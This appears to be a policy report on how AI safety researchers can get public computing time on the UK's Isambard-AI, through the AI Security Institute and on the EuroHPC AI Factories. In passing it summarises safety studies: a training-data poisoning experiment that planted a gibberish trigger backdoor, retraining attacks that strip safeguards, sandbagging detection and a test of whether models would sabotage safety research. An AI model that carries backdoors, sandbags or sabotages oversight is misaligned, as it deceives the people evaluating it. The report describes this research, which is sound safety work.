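Three months has about 2,190 hours, so Gateway's 10,000 GPU hours can keep four or five Isambard-AI chips running continuously for that time. A trillion-parameter model needs about sixteen to run comfortably, so Gateway can't support one for the full three months. For each route with a published award size, the table lists how many chips the award can keep running continuously.

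| Route | Open for applications | GPU hours per project | Time to use them | Chips in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | All year | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | All year | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator | 7 November 2025 to 16 January 2026 | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | 11 to 34 |
| AI for Science | 21 November to 21 December 2025 | 200,000 to 1 million | 6 months | 46 to 228 |
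| AI Open Access | 4 June to 17 July 2026 | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | 6 to 160 over a year |

The government ran an earlier call for big projects from 30 June to 7 July 2025, just before Isambard-AI fully opened. Only university groups and public research organisations could apply. They answered 17 questions online, and a panel of AI researchers quickly chose the winners. *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) does not give the size of the awards.

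Innovator was meant as the step up from Gateway. UKRI set aside about 2 million GPU hours for it, enough for 13 projects of the largest size or 40 of the smallest. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, applicants should already have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. Those who had not would spend the first month on trial and get the full award only after showing that their work ran properly at scale, for instance by using 10,000 GPU hours. That would mean keeping about fourteen chips busy for the whole month, which is hard for a newcomer. UKRI (2025) gave start dates between 16 February and 13 March 2026, one to two months after the application deadline.

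AI for Science offered much larger awards. Its total of 8 million hours was enough for eight of the largest projects or forty of the smallest. Two independent experts reviewed each application, according to UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*.

AI Open Access, the most recent of the large calls, had the same budget of 8 million hours but accepted requests for as little as 50,000. Five awards of the maximum size would have used 7 million hours. All of the time was on Isambard-AI, and projects could start from 24 August 2026, just over five weeks after the deadline. The *AI open access call* (2026) says projects would have usage quotas throughout, to keep access fair and predictable, but doesn't give their size. Quotas could be awkward for an examiner who wants to use most of an award in the few weeks after a model comes out.

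Innovator and AI Open Access used what UKRI calls distributed peer review, in which each applicant reviews about five other proposals. UKRI rejects applicants who miss the reviewing deadline, and it divides them into pools so that nobody scores a proposal that competes directly with their own. Proposals in the top tier get time first, and those in the middle tier may get what is left. A lottery decides some of the choices in both tiers. The lead of an academic project must be at least a lecturer or equivalent, so a postdoctoral researcher who ran a Gateway project might need a senior colleague to take over the application.

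UKRI can also pause projects from any of these three calls to make room for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". This could interrupt a safety team's work, but the government could also use the clause to clear space for an urgent examination of a dangerous model. UKRI doesn't define either phrase or mention AI safety, so an examiner can't rely on getting priority.

### Time set aside for other groups

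UKRI sometimes reserves time for a particular group. Its *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* promised fellows a total of up to 6 million GPU hours over three years, or 500,000 each. That is enough for each fellow to run nineteen chips continuously throughout. Fellows had to fill in a short, unscored form for planning and make a formal request later. They can review their needs every year, and hours that one fellow doesn't need can go to another. A similar reserved share would suit safety researchers well, because they could have hours available before a model was released.

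Start-ups can apply separately to Sovereign AI, which offers up to 1 million GPU hours each to a small number of companies it considers strategically important. In its first three months it received more than 200 applications for over 67 million hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The government responded in June 2026 by doubling the time available to these companies. The announcement doesn't give the original amount, so it is hard to tell how much time is left for everyone else.

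### Whether safety research fits the priorities

Safety research was supposed to be one of the scheme's priorities when the government commissioned Isambard-AI, but none of the large calls since then has listed it as a subject.

The one-week call of summer 2025 came closest to covering the examination of frontier models. Its priority areas were fundamental AI research ("especially embodied AI", which mostly means robots), biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. A study of how language models deceive people could have fit under fundamental research, and a study of their hacking abilities under national security.

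AI for Science was much harder to fit into. The listed subjects were materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technologies, and "AI-driven research and scientific discovery". *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) defines the last of these more narrowly than its name suggests, as building new AI models and virtual systems that will let science run automatically. A researcher working on the safety of automated laboratories might have argued that their work fit, but one testing whether a chatbot conceals its reasoning would have struggled to do so.

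AI Open Access kept the same subjects but broadened the last one, "AI for scientific discovery", to include work that UKRI had previously supported through Innovator, such as new algorithms and software tools. The list of examples was not exhaustive. This subject is the most likely route for a safety researcher to get time. For example, a team could propose a new method for finding out what a model represents internally and test it on a large open-weight model.

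Plain testing would be hard to fit under the same heading, because UKRI asked for projects that "accelerate AI-driven scientific discovery". BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes the call as open to anyone whose work matches the AI for Science priorities, so it was not fully open. The first selection criterion was how well a project matched the priority areas. A team that wanted to find out whether a particular model was dangerous would therefore have been at a disadvantage to a team working on fusion. Its reviewers would have been other applicants, many of them presumably from fusion, medicine and the other listed fields.

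Gateway offers the fewest hours of any route, but it is the most clearly open to safety researchers. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail), algorithms that can explain their decisions, and ways to detect bias. Much of interpretability and robustness research would easily fit these topics.

Only one call seems to have followed AI Open Access in the summer of 2026. The government added a cloud access call to its AIRR page on 17 July and no other call up to 25 August, according to govukdiff (2026), a site that records changes to government web pages. Calls announced in the autumn would not appear in that record. The cloud call was open for one week and offered about twenty small and medium-sized businesses up to £400,000 each in credit with commercial cloud providers. The selection criteria in *Cloud access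 call* (2026) were national benefit, impact, the difference the support would make and whether the team could deliver, with no mention of AI safety.

Cloud credit could be more useful to an examiner than supercomputer time, because some cloud companies also sell access to closed models. The guidance doesn't say whether the credit could pay for such access. Universities and charities couldn't apply for the credit.

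### Following one model through the system

If a developer had released the weights of a trillion-parameter model on 1 June 2026, a university team that wanted to study it would have had close to the best possible timing, because AI Open Access opened three days later.

The team takes a week to write its Gateway application and submits it on 8 June. The application can't include a link to the model, because UKRI rejects applications that contain web links. If UKRI's one-month estimate is right and the team is selected in any draw, it gets access to Isambard-AI around 8 July.

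If the team ran sixteen chips continuously, the award would last 26 days, until 3 August. By about 31 July the team would have used 90% of its hours and could ask for the 5,000-hour top-up, which would last until 16 August. In practice the team would lose some days to setup, and it might prefer to work in bursts, since it has until early October to use the hours.

The AI Open Access deadline is 17 July, nine days after the team gets access to the machine. By then, the team could have early results from about 3,500 GPU hours, which would help with the criterion on previous GPU use. But the team has to write the larger application while still getting the model to work, and then review up to five proposals from other applicants.

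If it wins, the larger project can start on 24 August, twelve weeks after the model's release. By then the developer may well have released a successor, because important models now tend to stay current for two to three months. The Gateway stage is therefore the part most likely to produce findings while people are still using the model. The larger award suits slower work, such as retraining the model in different ways or studying how its internals change. A request for 140,000 hours, a tenth of the maximum, would keep one copy of the model running for a year.

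A short delay would spoil this plan. If the team lost the Gateway draw and reapplied, it would probably get access in August, too late to include results from Isambard-AI in the larger application. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, ten days after AI Open Access closed. A team wanting to study it could apply to Gateway, but would have to wait for the next large call to get more computing time. UKRI opened large calls in November 2025 and June 2026, so a team that just misses one could wait around half a year.

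This team could not have used Zenith, which UKRI added to Gateway only on 15 October 2026. A team applying now probably should use it, because a trillion-parameter model needs half as many chips on Zenith as on Isambard-AI. UKRI counts a GPU hour the same on both machines, so the same award would last twice as long. However, AI Open Access was only for Isambard-AI. If the next large call is too, the team would have to move its software from Zenith's AMD chips to Isambard-AI's Nvidia chips between the two stages.

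It is better to secure computing time before the model is released. A team with a twelve-month AI Open Access award starting in August 2026 could examine models released up to the following August, within its quota. It would have to apply with a research question, such as how well a certain monitoring method works on new open-weight models, rather than a named model. Gateway doesn't let teams secure time this far ahead, because applicants must choose a start date within a month of applying and can't postpone it.

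### Who has had time

Safety researchers use Isambard-AI, but it is hard to tell how many or by which route they get access. There doesn't seem to be a complete public list of AIRR awards with the hours each project received. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports around 1,000 projects in the first year and describes ten of them.

Two of the ten projects are about AI safety: Geodesic Research's study of how stories about AI in the training data affect a model's behaviour, and a study of corrupted training documents that involved Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The AI Security Institute took part in both. Bristol chose the ten to show the machine's range, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all projects that are about safety.

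Bristol also reports GPU hours for some of the other projects, but not for these two. A team building financial forecasting models used 50,000 hours, and one studying human movement in video used 180,000. A project to build language models for Welsh, Irish and other British languages has used more than half a million, and the medical company Prima Mente received a million through Sovereign AI. These figures are a rough guide to what the scheme will support. The safety training runs described earlier are smaller, at about 20,000 hours each.

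Published papers give a broader picture, because researchers who use Isambard-AI usually thank it in a standard form of words. A full-text search of arXiv, the main site for unpublished computer science papers, for those words finds at least five papers on safety or interpretability from 2026:

- *MoRFI* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a model's activations into recognisable features, on three language models.
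- *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) looks at whether a model trained to reason more briefly still writes out its reasoning honestly enough for people to monitor.
- *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) studies monitors that watch a model's internal activity.
- *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) is about checking AI systems that generate medical images.
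- *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* is the biological study mentioned earlier.

The search also finds papers on related questions, such as *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), on models that interpret video. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) is about when in training a model's answers become more alike. Its researchers used computers at Sheffield and Oxford, Isambard-AI and, through EuroHPC, the Italian machine Leonardo. Two of them, supported by a grant from Responsible AI UK, also worked on the reasoning paper. Getting time from four places for one paper takes a lot of administration, which suggests that no single source gave them everything they needed.

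These papers are decent evidence that university researchers can do safety work on Isambard-AI without a dedicated call, but much weaker evidence of how easily they can do it, because the acknowledgements don't give the hours or the access route. Most cite the same grant number, which belongs to the machine rather than the project. One exception, the drug discovery paper *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist* (2026), quotes the award number AIRR-GW-2026-01-01, in which GW presumably stands for Gateway. If UKRI made everyone quote an award number like this, outsiders could work out which routes safety researchers use.

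The search misses projects that have not yet produced a paper, papers that appear only in journals, and work by companies and government testers who don't publish. It also misses researchers who acknowledge the machine in their own words, as Geodesic Research did in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. It did not cover Dawn, so Cambridge's share of safety work is unknown. The biggest gap is rejected applicants. Bristol says every call has been oversubscribed, but without figures for how many safety projects applied, nobody outside the scheme can say whether the missing heading has reduced their time on the machines.

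## What computing the UK's AI Security Institute can use

The government has promised the AI Security Institute (AISI) special access to the AI Research Resource (AIRR) since 2023, so AISI should not have to compete with university groups for time on Isambard-AI. Researchers working with AISI have used the machine. But no figure for AISI's GPU hours seems to have been published, so it is hard to tell how much computing the promise provides.

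### What the government promised

The promise of priority access dates from 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit, when the government raised AIRR's funding from £100 million to £300 million. In the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost*, ministers offered the Frontier AI Taskforce, which was about to become AISI, "priority access", but said only that the machines would "support" AISI's work. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* also describes the priority as the Taskforce's.

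The distinction stopped mattering when the Taskforce became AISI the same month. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that AISI "will receive priority access to state-of-the-art compute" from AIRR, and the sentence remained after a January 2024 update.

Neither government document promised AISI a specific amount of computing. The £300 million was for the whole of AIRR, which AISI would share with other users. AISI also inherited the Taskforce's budget, which began at £100 million and had to cover staff and research as well as any computing AISI bought. The government didn't explain whether priority meant a reserved share of the hours, just a faster queue, or something else.

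AISI's priority access covered little computing at first. The government expected both Dawn and Isambard-AI to be running from summer 2024, but most of Isambard-AI opened a year later. Until then, AISI could have used only Dawn and the 168 chips of Isambard-AI's first phase.

The UK government made a stronger promise in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025), to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and for Sovereign AI. Each would have its own track, separate from the calls for scientists and general users, and would decide how to use its capacity. That sounds like a reserved share, which would suit AISI much better than a faster queue because it could have chips ready when a developer offered a model for one to three weeks. But the government did not commit to a number of hours or a percentage.

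Ministers have not always mentioned AISI when describing who AIRR is for. In the government's January 2025 response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, they promised that researchers and small businesses could start using the machines early that year. In a written answer to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026), a junior science minister, listed the users as scientists, public sector organisations, start-ups and small businesses. AISI is a public sector organisation, so this list is consistent with the roadmap, but it does not single out AISI.

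### Whether the promise became a rule

The rules for AISI's access are harder to find than the promises of access. Williams and Alam's April 2024 slides on Isambard-AI list AISI among the sources of demand that the access system has to manage, alongside the public allocation schemes and the shares of two local institutions. The slides give no percentages. One of the local institutions, the University of Bristol, is now known to have a 5% share, but no later document seems to give a figure for AISI.

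Isambard-AI's designers expected AISI to use it. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), a paper on how people log in to the machine, says the system had to support AISI's mission and therefore meet government standards for access control and cybersecurity.

However, the grant terms that Williams and Alam summarise let UKRI decide who used Isambard-AI and who had priority, so AISI would have had priority only if UKRI chose to give it. The roadmap's promise that AISI would allocate its own capacity suggests a different arrangement, but the roadmap is a policy paper and does not set access rules.

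The current public guidance doesn't mention that arrangement. AISI doesn't appear in BriCS's list of bodies that allocate time, or in the clause that lets UKRI pause projects for urgent national needs.

This is only weak evidence that AISI has no allocation, because Sovereign AI has to advertise to attract applications from companies, whereas AISI can use its hours without telling anyone. Still, the same commitment in the roadmap covered both bodies, and Sovereign AI has published much more. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* gives the maximum award for each company, and Sovereign AI has also published how many hours companies asked for.

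Even a small share of Isambard-AI would support a lot of work, so the size of AISI's share matters. The table shows what different shares would provide over a year if the machine ran at full capacity. The last two columns show alternative uses of the same hours.

| Share of Isambard-AI | GPU hours a year | Copies of a trillion-parameter model running all year (16 chips each) | Or training runs of 20,000 GPU hours |
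|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 477,000 | 3 | 23 |
| 5% | 2.4 million | 17 | 119 |
| 10% | 4.8 million | 34 | 238 |

With 1%, AISI could either keep a few large open-weight models available at all times or run a reasonably sized programme of training experiments, and 5% would comfortably cover both.

### What AISI and its partners have run at Bristol

The best-documented projects involving both AISI and the Bristol machines study training and safeguards. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 collaboration between AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI, tested whether leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data makes the model safer to release openly. The researchers filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then attacked the models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material.

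The filtered models withstood far more retraining than models protected by the usual methods, which developers apply after the main training. They did no worse on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering would not stop an attacker who already had the right documents.

The researchers ran only the attacks on a public machine. They developed their filters on chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave and trained the models on 128 rented H100s. They probably had little choice, because before summer 2025 a run of that size would have used three-quarters of Isambard-AI's available chips. The attacks needed much less computing. Retraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly 11 GPU hours at the speed of Tice and colleagues' training runs. Even if the real runs were several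 times less efficient, a hundred such attacks would fit within one Gateway award.

The acknowledgements mention the "Isambard compute cluster" but not which of Bristol's machines it was. It was probably Isambard-AI, since Isambard 3 consists mainly of conventional processors. The acknowledgements also don't specify who arranged the computing time. It was most likely AISI, because EleutherAI is American and AIRR projects have to take place in the UK.

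By 2026, AISI's partners were also using Isambard-AI to train models from scratch. AISI took part in the study by Tice and colleagues at Geodesic Research. The new training for that study used about an eighth of the GPU hours that a 1% share of Isambard-AI would provide in a year.

AISI also took part in the study of corrupted training documents with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents, which taught the models to write gibberish in response to a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. An attacker would therefore not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, contrary to the earlier assumption. Training one 13-billion-parameter model on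 260 billion tokens would take about 18,000 GPU hours at the same speed as before. It isn't clear which of the project's runs took place at Bristol.

These studies are good evidence that AISI and its partners can use Isambard-AI for substantial research. They don't show that the researchers had priority, because they don't indicate how long the researchers waited or whether their work was put ahead of anyone else's.

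The website AI Tech Connect makes a much bigger claim, that Isambard-AI is AISI's main machine for evaluations and that AISI has a ring-fenced share of it. It cites no document for the share, and its own example, a test of whether AI models would sabotage safety research, counts against the claim. All four models tested were closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and another closed model simulated the responses of the tools they used. Unless the companies handed over the models' weights, Isambard-AI could have run little more than the software around the test.

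### Cloud computing and developers' services

AISI seems to do much of its everyday work in the cloud. Its job notice for a *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* describes a new security team working in "a largely greenfield cloud environment", meaning one that AISI is building mostly from scratch. The team's work includes protecting models and data. In another notice, AISI offers recruits "ample compute" and pre-release access to several frontier models. "Ample" may exaggerate, since job notices are meant to attract applicants. Neither notice includes the supplier or the amount of compute.

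Cloud computing lets AISI build a simulated office network for an AI agent to attack, wipe it afterwards and start again, without affecting hundreds of unrelated users. AISI can also rent the x86 processors that Isambard-AI lacks.

AISI's spending on cloud computing is as hard to find as its share of Isambard-AI. The most relevant procurement record is the *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), in which the science department (DSIT) announced plans in January 2025 for a three-year, £19.5 million purchasing arrangement for AISI. It covers outside help with model evaluations, research, code and studies involving human participants, but doesn't list computing. DSIT said it was not looking for suppliers of AI licences or deployment because it had other ways to buy them. AISI may well buy cloud time through general government agreements, in which case the contracts might not name it.

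AISI relies on developers' own services to test closed models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe access to models before deployment as central to how AISI works, and say this testing has found dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI's best-known work therefore depends mainly on agreements with companies, and a larger share of Isambard-AI would do little to help that work.

### Which of AISI's work suits a supercomputer

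The first use the government lists for AISI's dedicated track is evaluating foundation models, which are large models that can do many different tasks. In practice this means open-weight models, unless a developer agrees to put a closed one on a public machine. AISI already tests open-weight models, and the results are becoming more relevant to the frontier as the gap narrows. On hacking tasks, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

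Safeguards research is an even better fit. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safety training, and the developer cannot take the weights back. AISI can only find out how easily this works by trying it, which requires the weights and its own chips. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* are a small example. Fully retraining a trillion-parameter model would take at least 42 of Isambard-AI's nodes, so a reserved block of chips would be very useful. Interpretability research is also a good fit and often needs fewer chips.

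Some behavioural testing is coming to need less computing, which weakens the case for giving it large amounts. In an AISI study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates how much each question reveals about the test-taker. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refused requests, how truthful they were, and how they handled harm that depends on context.

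The method can also choose each question based on the model's earlier answers. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen this way were enough to estimate a model's score, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. The method could also detect some simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. It could detect cases where a company had changed the model behind its service, which is useful to an examiner who can't see which model is answering. It won't help as much with long agent tasks, where a single attempt can cost more than an entire multiple-choice test.

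AISI's riskiest tests are poorly suited to a shared supercomputer. More chips would not have shortened the pause in its evaluation work after the hacking incident it disclosed in August 2026. AISI says it was able to resume most of that work around the beginning of October, after making security changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

Public computing would matter more to AISI if companies stopped sharing their models with it, as seemed possible in September 2026. AISI could still examine open-weight models and study safeguards at Bristol, but it would learn about the newest closed models only after their release.

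### Computing for outside researchers

AISI has given at least one group, Geodesic Research, access to public computing. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* acknowledges this access. This is the best available evidence that the dedicated track exists in practice, because AISI could hardly grant access unless it controlled some computing time or had an arrangement with those who did. But it is a single acknowledgement, and it doesn't include the number of hours or how another group could request the same help.

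The Alignment Project, AISI's main grant programme for work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), takes a different approach. At its launch, the UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute research grants, "cloud compute resources" or investment in start-ups. Most of the cloud computing would presumably come from companies, some of which also develop frontier models or invest in the firms that do. A researcher's computing could therefore depend on a company with an interest in the findings, though this need not bias the research if the supplier has no say over projects or results.

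The largest offer of computing specifically for safety research in the UK also comes from a company. In October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million of computing over five years. According to *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (The News International, 2026), the computing is for British academic laboratories working on the safety of AI agents. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that the laboratories will get access through UK-based cloud companies that use Nvidia's chips.

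Assuming an H100 hour costs $2 to $4, $50 million would buy 12.5 to 25 million GPU hours a year, a quarter to half of what Isambard-AI can supply. The real figure could be quite different, because Nvidia may value its donation at list prices or provide newer chips.

Meese (2026), in *Nvidia donerer regnekraft til KI-forskning i Storbritannia*, reports that Nvidia's donated computing is meant for testing AI agents and strengthening the safeguards on more capable models. It is unclear whether AISI has any role in allocating it. Nvidia also sells chips to most of the leading AI developers, so it is not a disinterested donor. Even so, university researchers may find it easier to get computing time for a safety project from Nvidia than from AIRR, whose large calls have not listed safety as a subject.

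### How to find out what AISI gets

A breakdown of Isambard-AI's GPU hours by the body that allocated them would show how much AISI uses. The figures should exist, because every project on the machine has its own identifier and quota. The government could publish AISI's total without revealing which models AISI had tested.

The London Economics evaluation of AIRR is the obvious published place to look for such a breakdown. The government paid about £265,000 for it and asked, among other things, whether the programme had led to "safer AI" (Contracts Finder, 2025). Salmon, summarising the findings, reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions, but gives no figure for AISI.

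A total for past use would still not show whether AISI had a guaranteed share. The government would have to publish the terms of the dedicated track: how many hours AISI can use, how quickly it can claim them, and what happens when the machine is full. These terms are becoming more important as demand nears the machine's capacity. London Economics linked this pressure on capacity particularly to Sovereign AI's allocations.

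An MP could ask for both figures. In April 2026, one asked how much computing capacity Isambard-AI and Dawn had on three dates, and Narayan replied within a week.

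## The EuroHPC AI Factories and who may use them

EuroHPC has several times as much public AI computing as the UK, and researchers and small companies can use it for free. Small companies can get time within days of applying. University groups and public bodies can get large awards of computing time, but they may have to wait until three months after a model comes out, when a newer one may already have replaced it.

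### How the EU and the host countries share a machine

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU, or EuroHPC) is an EU body based in Luxembourg. The European Commission, 37 countries and three private members sit on its governing board, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). It buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them, and the EU gets computing time in proportion to what it pays. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), which founded EuroHPC, limits the EU to 50% of the time on the largest machines and 35% on mid-range ones, and the host countries get the rest.

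EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of computing time, known as Union access time, through its own calls, and host countries decide how to use their share. A Finnish safety group can therefore apply to both EuroHPC and Finland for time on LUMI, the EuroHPC machine in Finland, while an Irish group could normally apply only through EuroHPC's calls.

JUPITER, the biggest EuroHPC machine, can supply at most 206 million GPU hours a year. If the EU has the full 50%, its share is about 103 million hours, more than twice what all of Isambard-AI can provide.

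The AI Factories date from 2024, when the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) amended EuroHPC's founding law. They were meant to offer computing and services for training large AI models and helping people adopt them. The access rules therefore favour people who build or apply AI, and examiners have to seek access under those same rules.

### Which machines are running

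EuroHPC has 19 AI Factories and 13 antennas, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. An antenna has support staff, but its users depend on a partner factory's supercomputer. Many factories don't have their new supercomputers yet, so most capacity in late 2026 comes from four large machines.

| Machine | AI chips | Fast memory per chip | H100-equivalents | Chips to run a trillion-parameter model |
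|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 Nvidia GH200 | 96 GB | about 24,000 | 16 |
| LUMI, Finland | 11,912 AMD MI250X | 128 GB | about 4,600 | 12 |
| Leonardo, Italy | 13,824 Nvidia A100 | 64 GB | about 5,100 | 24 |
| MareNostrum 5, Spain | 4,480 Nvidia H100 | 64 GB | about 4,500 | 24 |

The chip counts are from the Wikipedia article *European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*. The H100-equivalents are based on peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. The last column is based on 1,536 GB of memory for the model, the same as four nodes of Isambard-AI.

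JUPITER has more AI computing power than the other three combined, and each of those three is a little smaller than Isambard-AI. JUPITER also uses the same type of chip as Isambard-AI, so software should move easily between them. LUMI's AMD chips are closer to Zenith's. Leonardo's A100 chips date from 2020 and have no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. If a model is released in that format, examiners may have to convert it to 16 bits, which doubles the memory it needs.

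Two new mid-range machines opened in 2026. Arrhenius, in Sweden, has 1,528 GH200 chips, according to EuroHPC JU. European users could already apply for access in June (EuroHPC JU, *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500*, 2026), and the machine officially opened on 8 September (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Daedalus, in Greece, entered the world supercomputer ranking in June and officially opened on 19 October, but users were due to get access only gradually from December (EconoTimes, *Greece Inaugurates Daedalus Supercomputer, Plans December Access*, 2026).

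Other machines are further behind. In late 2025, *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a set of slides from the Czech National Competence Centre in HPC, which helps EuroHPC applicants, listed Alice Recoque in France and Levente in Hungary as expected in 2026. Alice Recoque is now due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). In March 2026, EuroHPC still listed Levente as "in preparation".

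Alice Recoque will suit examiners well when it arrives. Each node will have four chips with 432 GB of memory apiece, so a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits will fit in a single node with about 700 GB to spare.

EuroHPC plans 15 new supercomputers designed for AI, plus one major upgrade. In August 2026 it ordered LUMI-AI, which will cost €387.8 million and have about ten times the AI capacity of LUMI. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was only the sixth contract for an AI Factory machine, and that installation will start in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC published its decision to seek bids for PIAST, a Polish machine, only in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*. An examiner who applies to the AI Factories in the next few months will therefore mostly choose among existing machines.

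### The access modes

EuroHPC has eight application routes, which it calls access modes. Three serve industry, one serves scientific work with AI, and four are older routes for supercomputing in general. EuroHPC counts the industrial awards in GPU hours and most of the others in node hours. The table converts node hours to GPU hours using four chips per node, the number on all four of the large machines.

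| Mode | GPU hours per award | Time to use them | Wait for a decision or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a deadline; two deadlines a month |
| AI for Science | 80,000 to 360,000 | 6 months | Up to 1 month after a deadline; six deadlines in 2026 |
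| Benchmark | 800 to 10,000 | 2 to 3 months | 2 weeks after a monthly deadline |
| Development | 3,200 to 18,000 | 6 to 12 months | 2 weeks after a monthly deadline |
| Regular | 100,000 to 880,000 on JUPITER | 12 months | 4 months after a deadline; two deadlines a year |
| Extreme Scale | At least 400,000 | 12 months | 6 months after a deadline; two deadlines a year |

These sizes come from the Czech slides, and EuroHPC may have changed some since. The largest Benchmark and Development awards may be for the machines' conventional processors, in which case an AI project would get less.

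Playground and Fast Lane accept applications at any time. EuroHPC takes them in order of arrival and checks only that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) describes Playground as a way for small companies and beginners to try out the machines. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes Fast Lane as a mode for small companies and start-ups that already know how to use a supercomputer. Each award in either mode covers only one machine.

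Large Scale applications also go through a competitive review of the project's innovation and likely impact. The ten-day target for access comes from a copy of the call on Granted AI, a website that lists grants.

All three industrial modes are free for start-ups and other small companies doing innovative work, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. Larger companies can pay for time. The founding law sets the price at market rates and limits paid commercial use to 20% of the EU's time on each machine.

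The scientific mode, in full AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, is open to academics, research institutes and public authorities, and to companies that take part in EU-funded research. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) lists deadlines about every two months in 2026, from 27 February to 11 December. Experts judge each proposal on its excellence, its innovation and impact, and how well the team has planned the work. EuroHPC then makes awards in order of arrival, which favours early applicants.

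The minimum award of 80,000 GPU hours is too large for many safety studies. Many of those described earlier used a few hundred GPU hours, and Tice and colleagues used fewer than 80,000 to train three models from scratch. A team with a small project would have to use Benchmark or Development access, which EuroHPC designed for testing and improving code.

### Limits and priorities within the modes

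In June 2025, EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* capped AI for Science at 25% of EuroHPC's share of computing time and the industrial modes at 30%. EuroHPC's March 2026 slides describe the same modes but give neither cap, so the figures may be out of date.

If EuroHPC applied a 25% cap evenly across its machines, AI for Science would still get about 26 million GPU hours a year on JUPITER alone. That is enough for about 70 awards of the largest size.

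Demand is probably a bigger problem for applicants than the cap. At some point EuroHPC closed Leonardo and MeluXina, a smaller machine in Luxembourg, to AI for Science applicants because too many people wanted them, according to a copy of the call on Granted AI. In the current call, EuroHPC still warns that parts of some machines may be unavailable and advises applicants to choose another machine.

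EuroHPC gives some applicants priority, but not for working on safety. The 2025 policy admitted EU-funded research projects to the AI for Science mode without further evaluation and put them ahead of other applicants. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council, which funds start-ups, got the same treatment in the industrial modes. A safety group could gain priority by first winning an EU research grant, but that would take far longer than the life of a model, so this route would help only groups with long-running programmes.

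### A model released on 1 July 2026

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a trillion-parameter model on 1 July 2026, and a university team in the EU wants to study it. The AI for Science deadline passed at 10:00 on 30 June. The next one is 1 September, although IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026* gives 31 August, so a careful team would submit by the earlier date. EuroHPC can take another month to provide access, so the team may not start until 1 October, three months after the release.

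This timing is close to the worst case. If the developer had published the model in late August and the team had applied quickly, the team could have started within about five weeks. The wait for this mode therefore varies between one and three months, depending on a release date that the team doesn't control.

The team would at least have plenty of computing. Running one copy of the model on sixteen of JUPITER's chips for six months takes about 70,000 GPU hours, which even the smallest award would cover. The same award could also cover 20 days on 168 chips, which is enough chips to fully retrain a trillion-parameter model.

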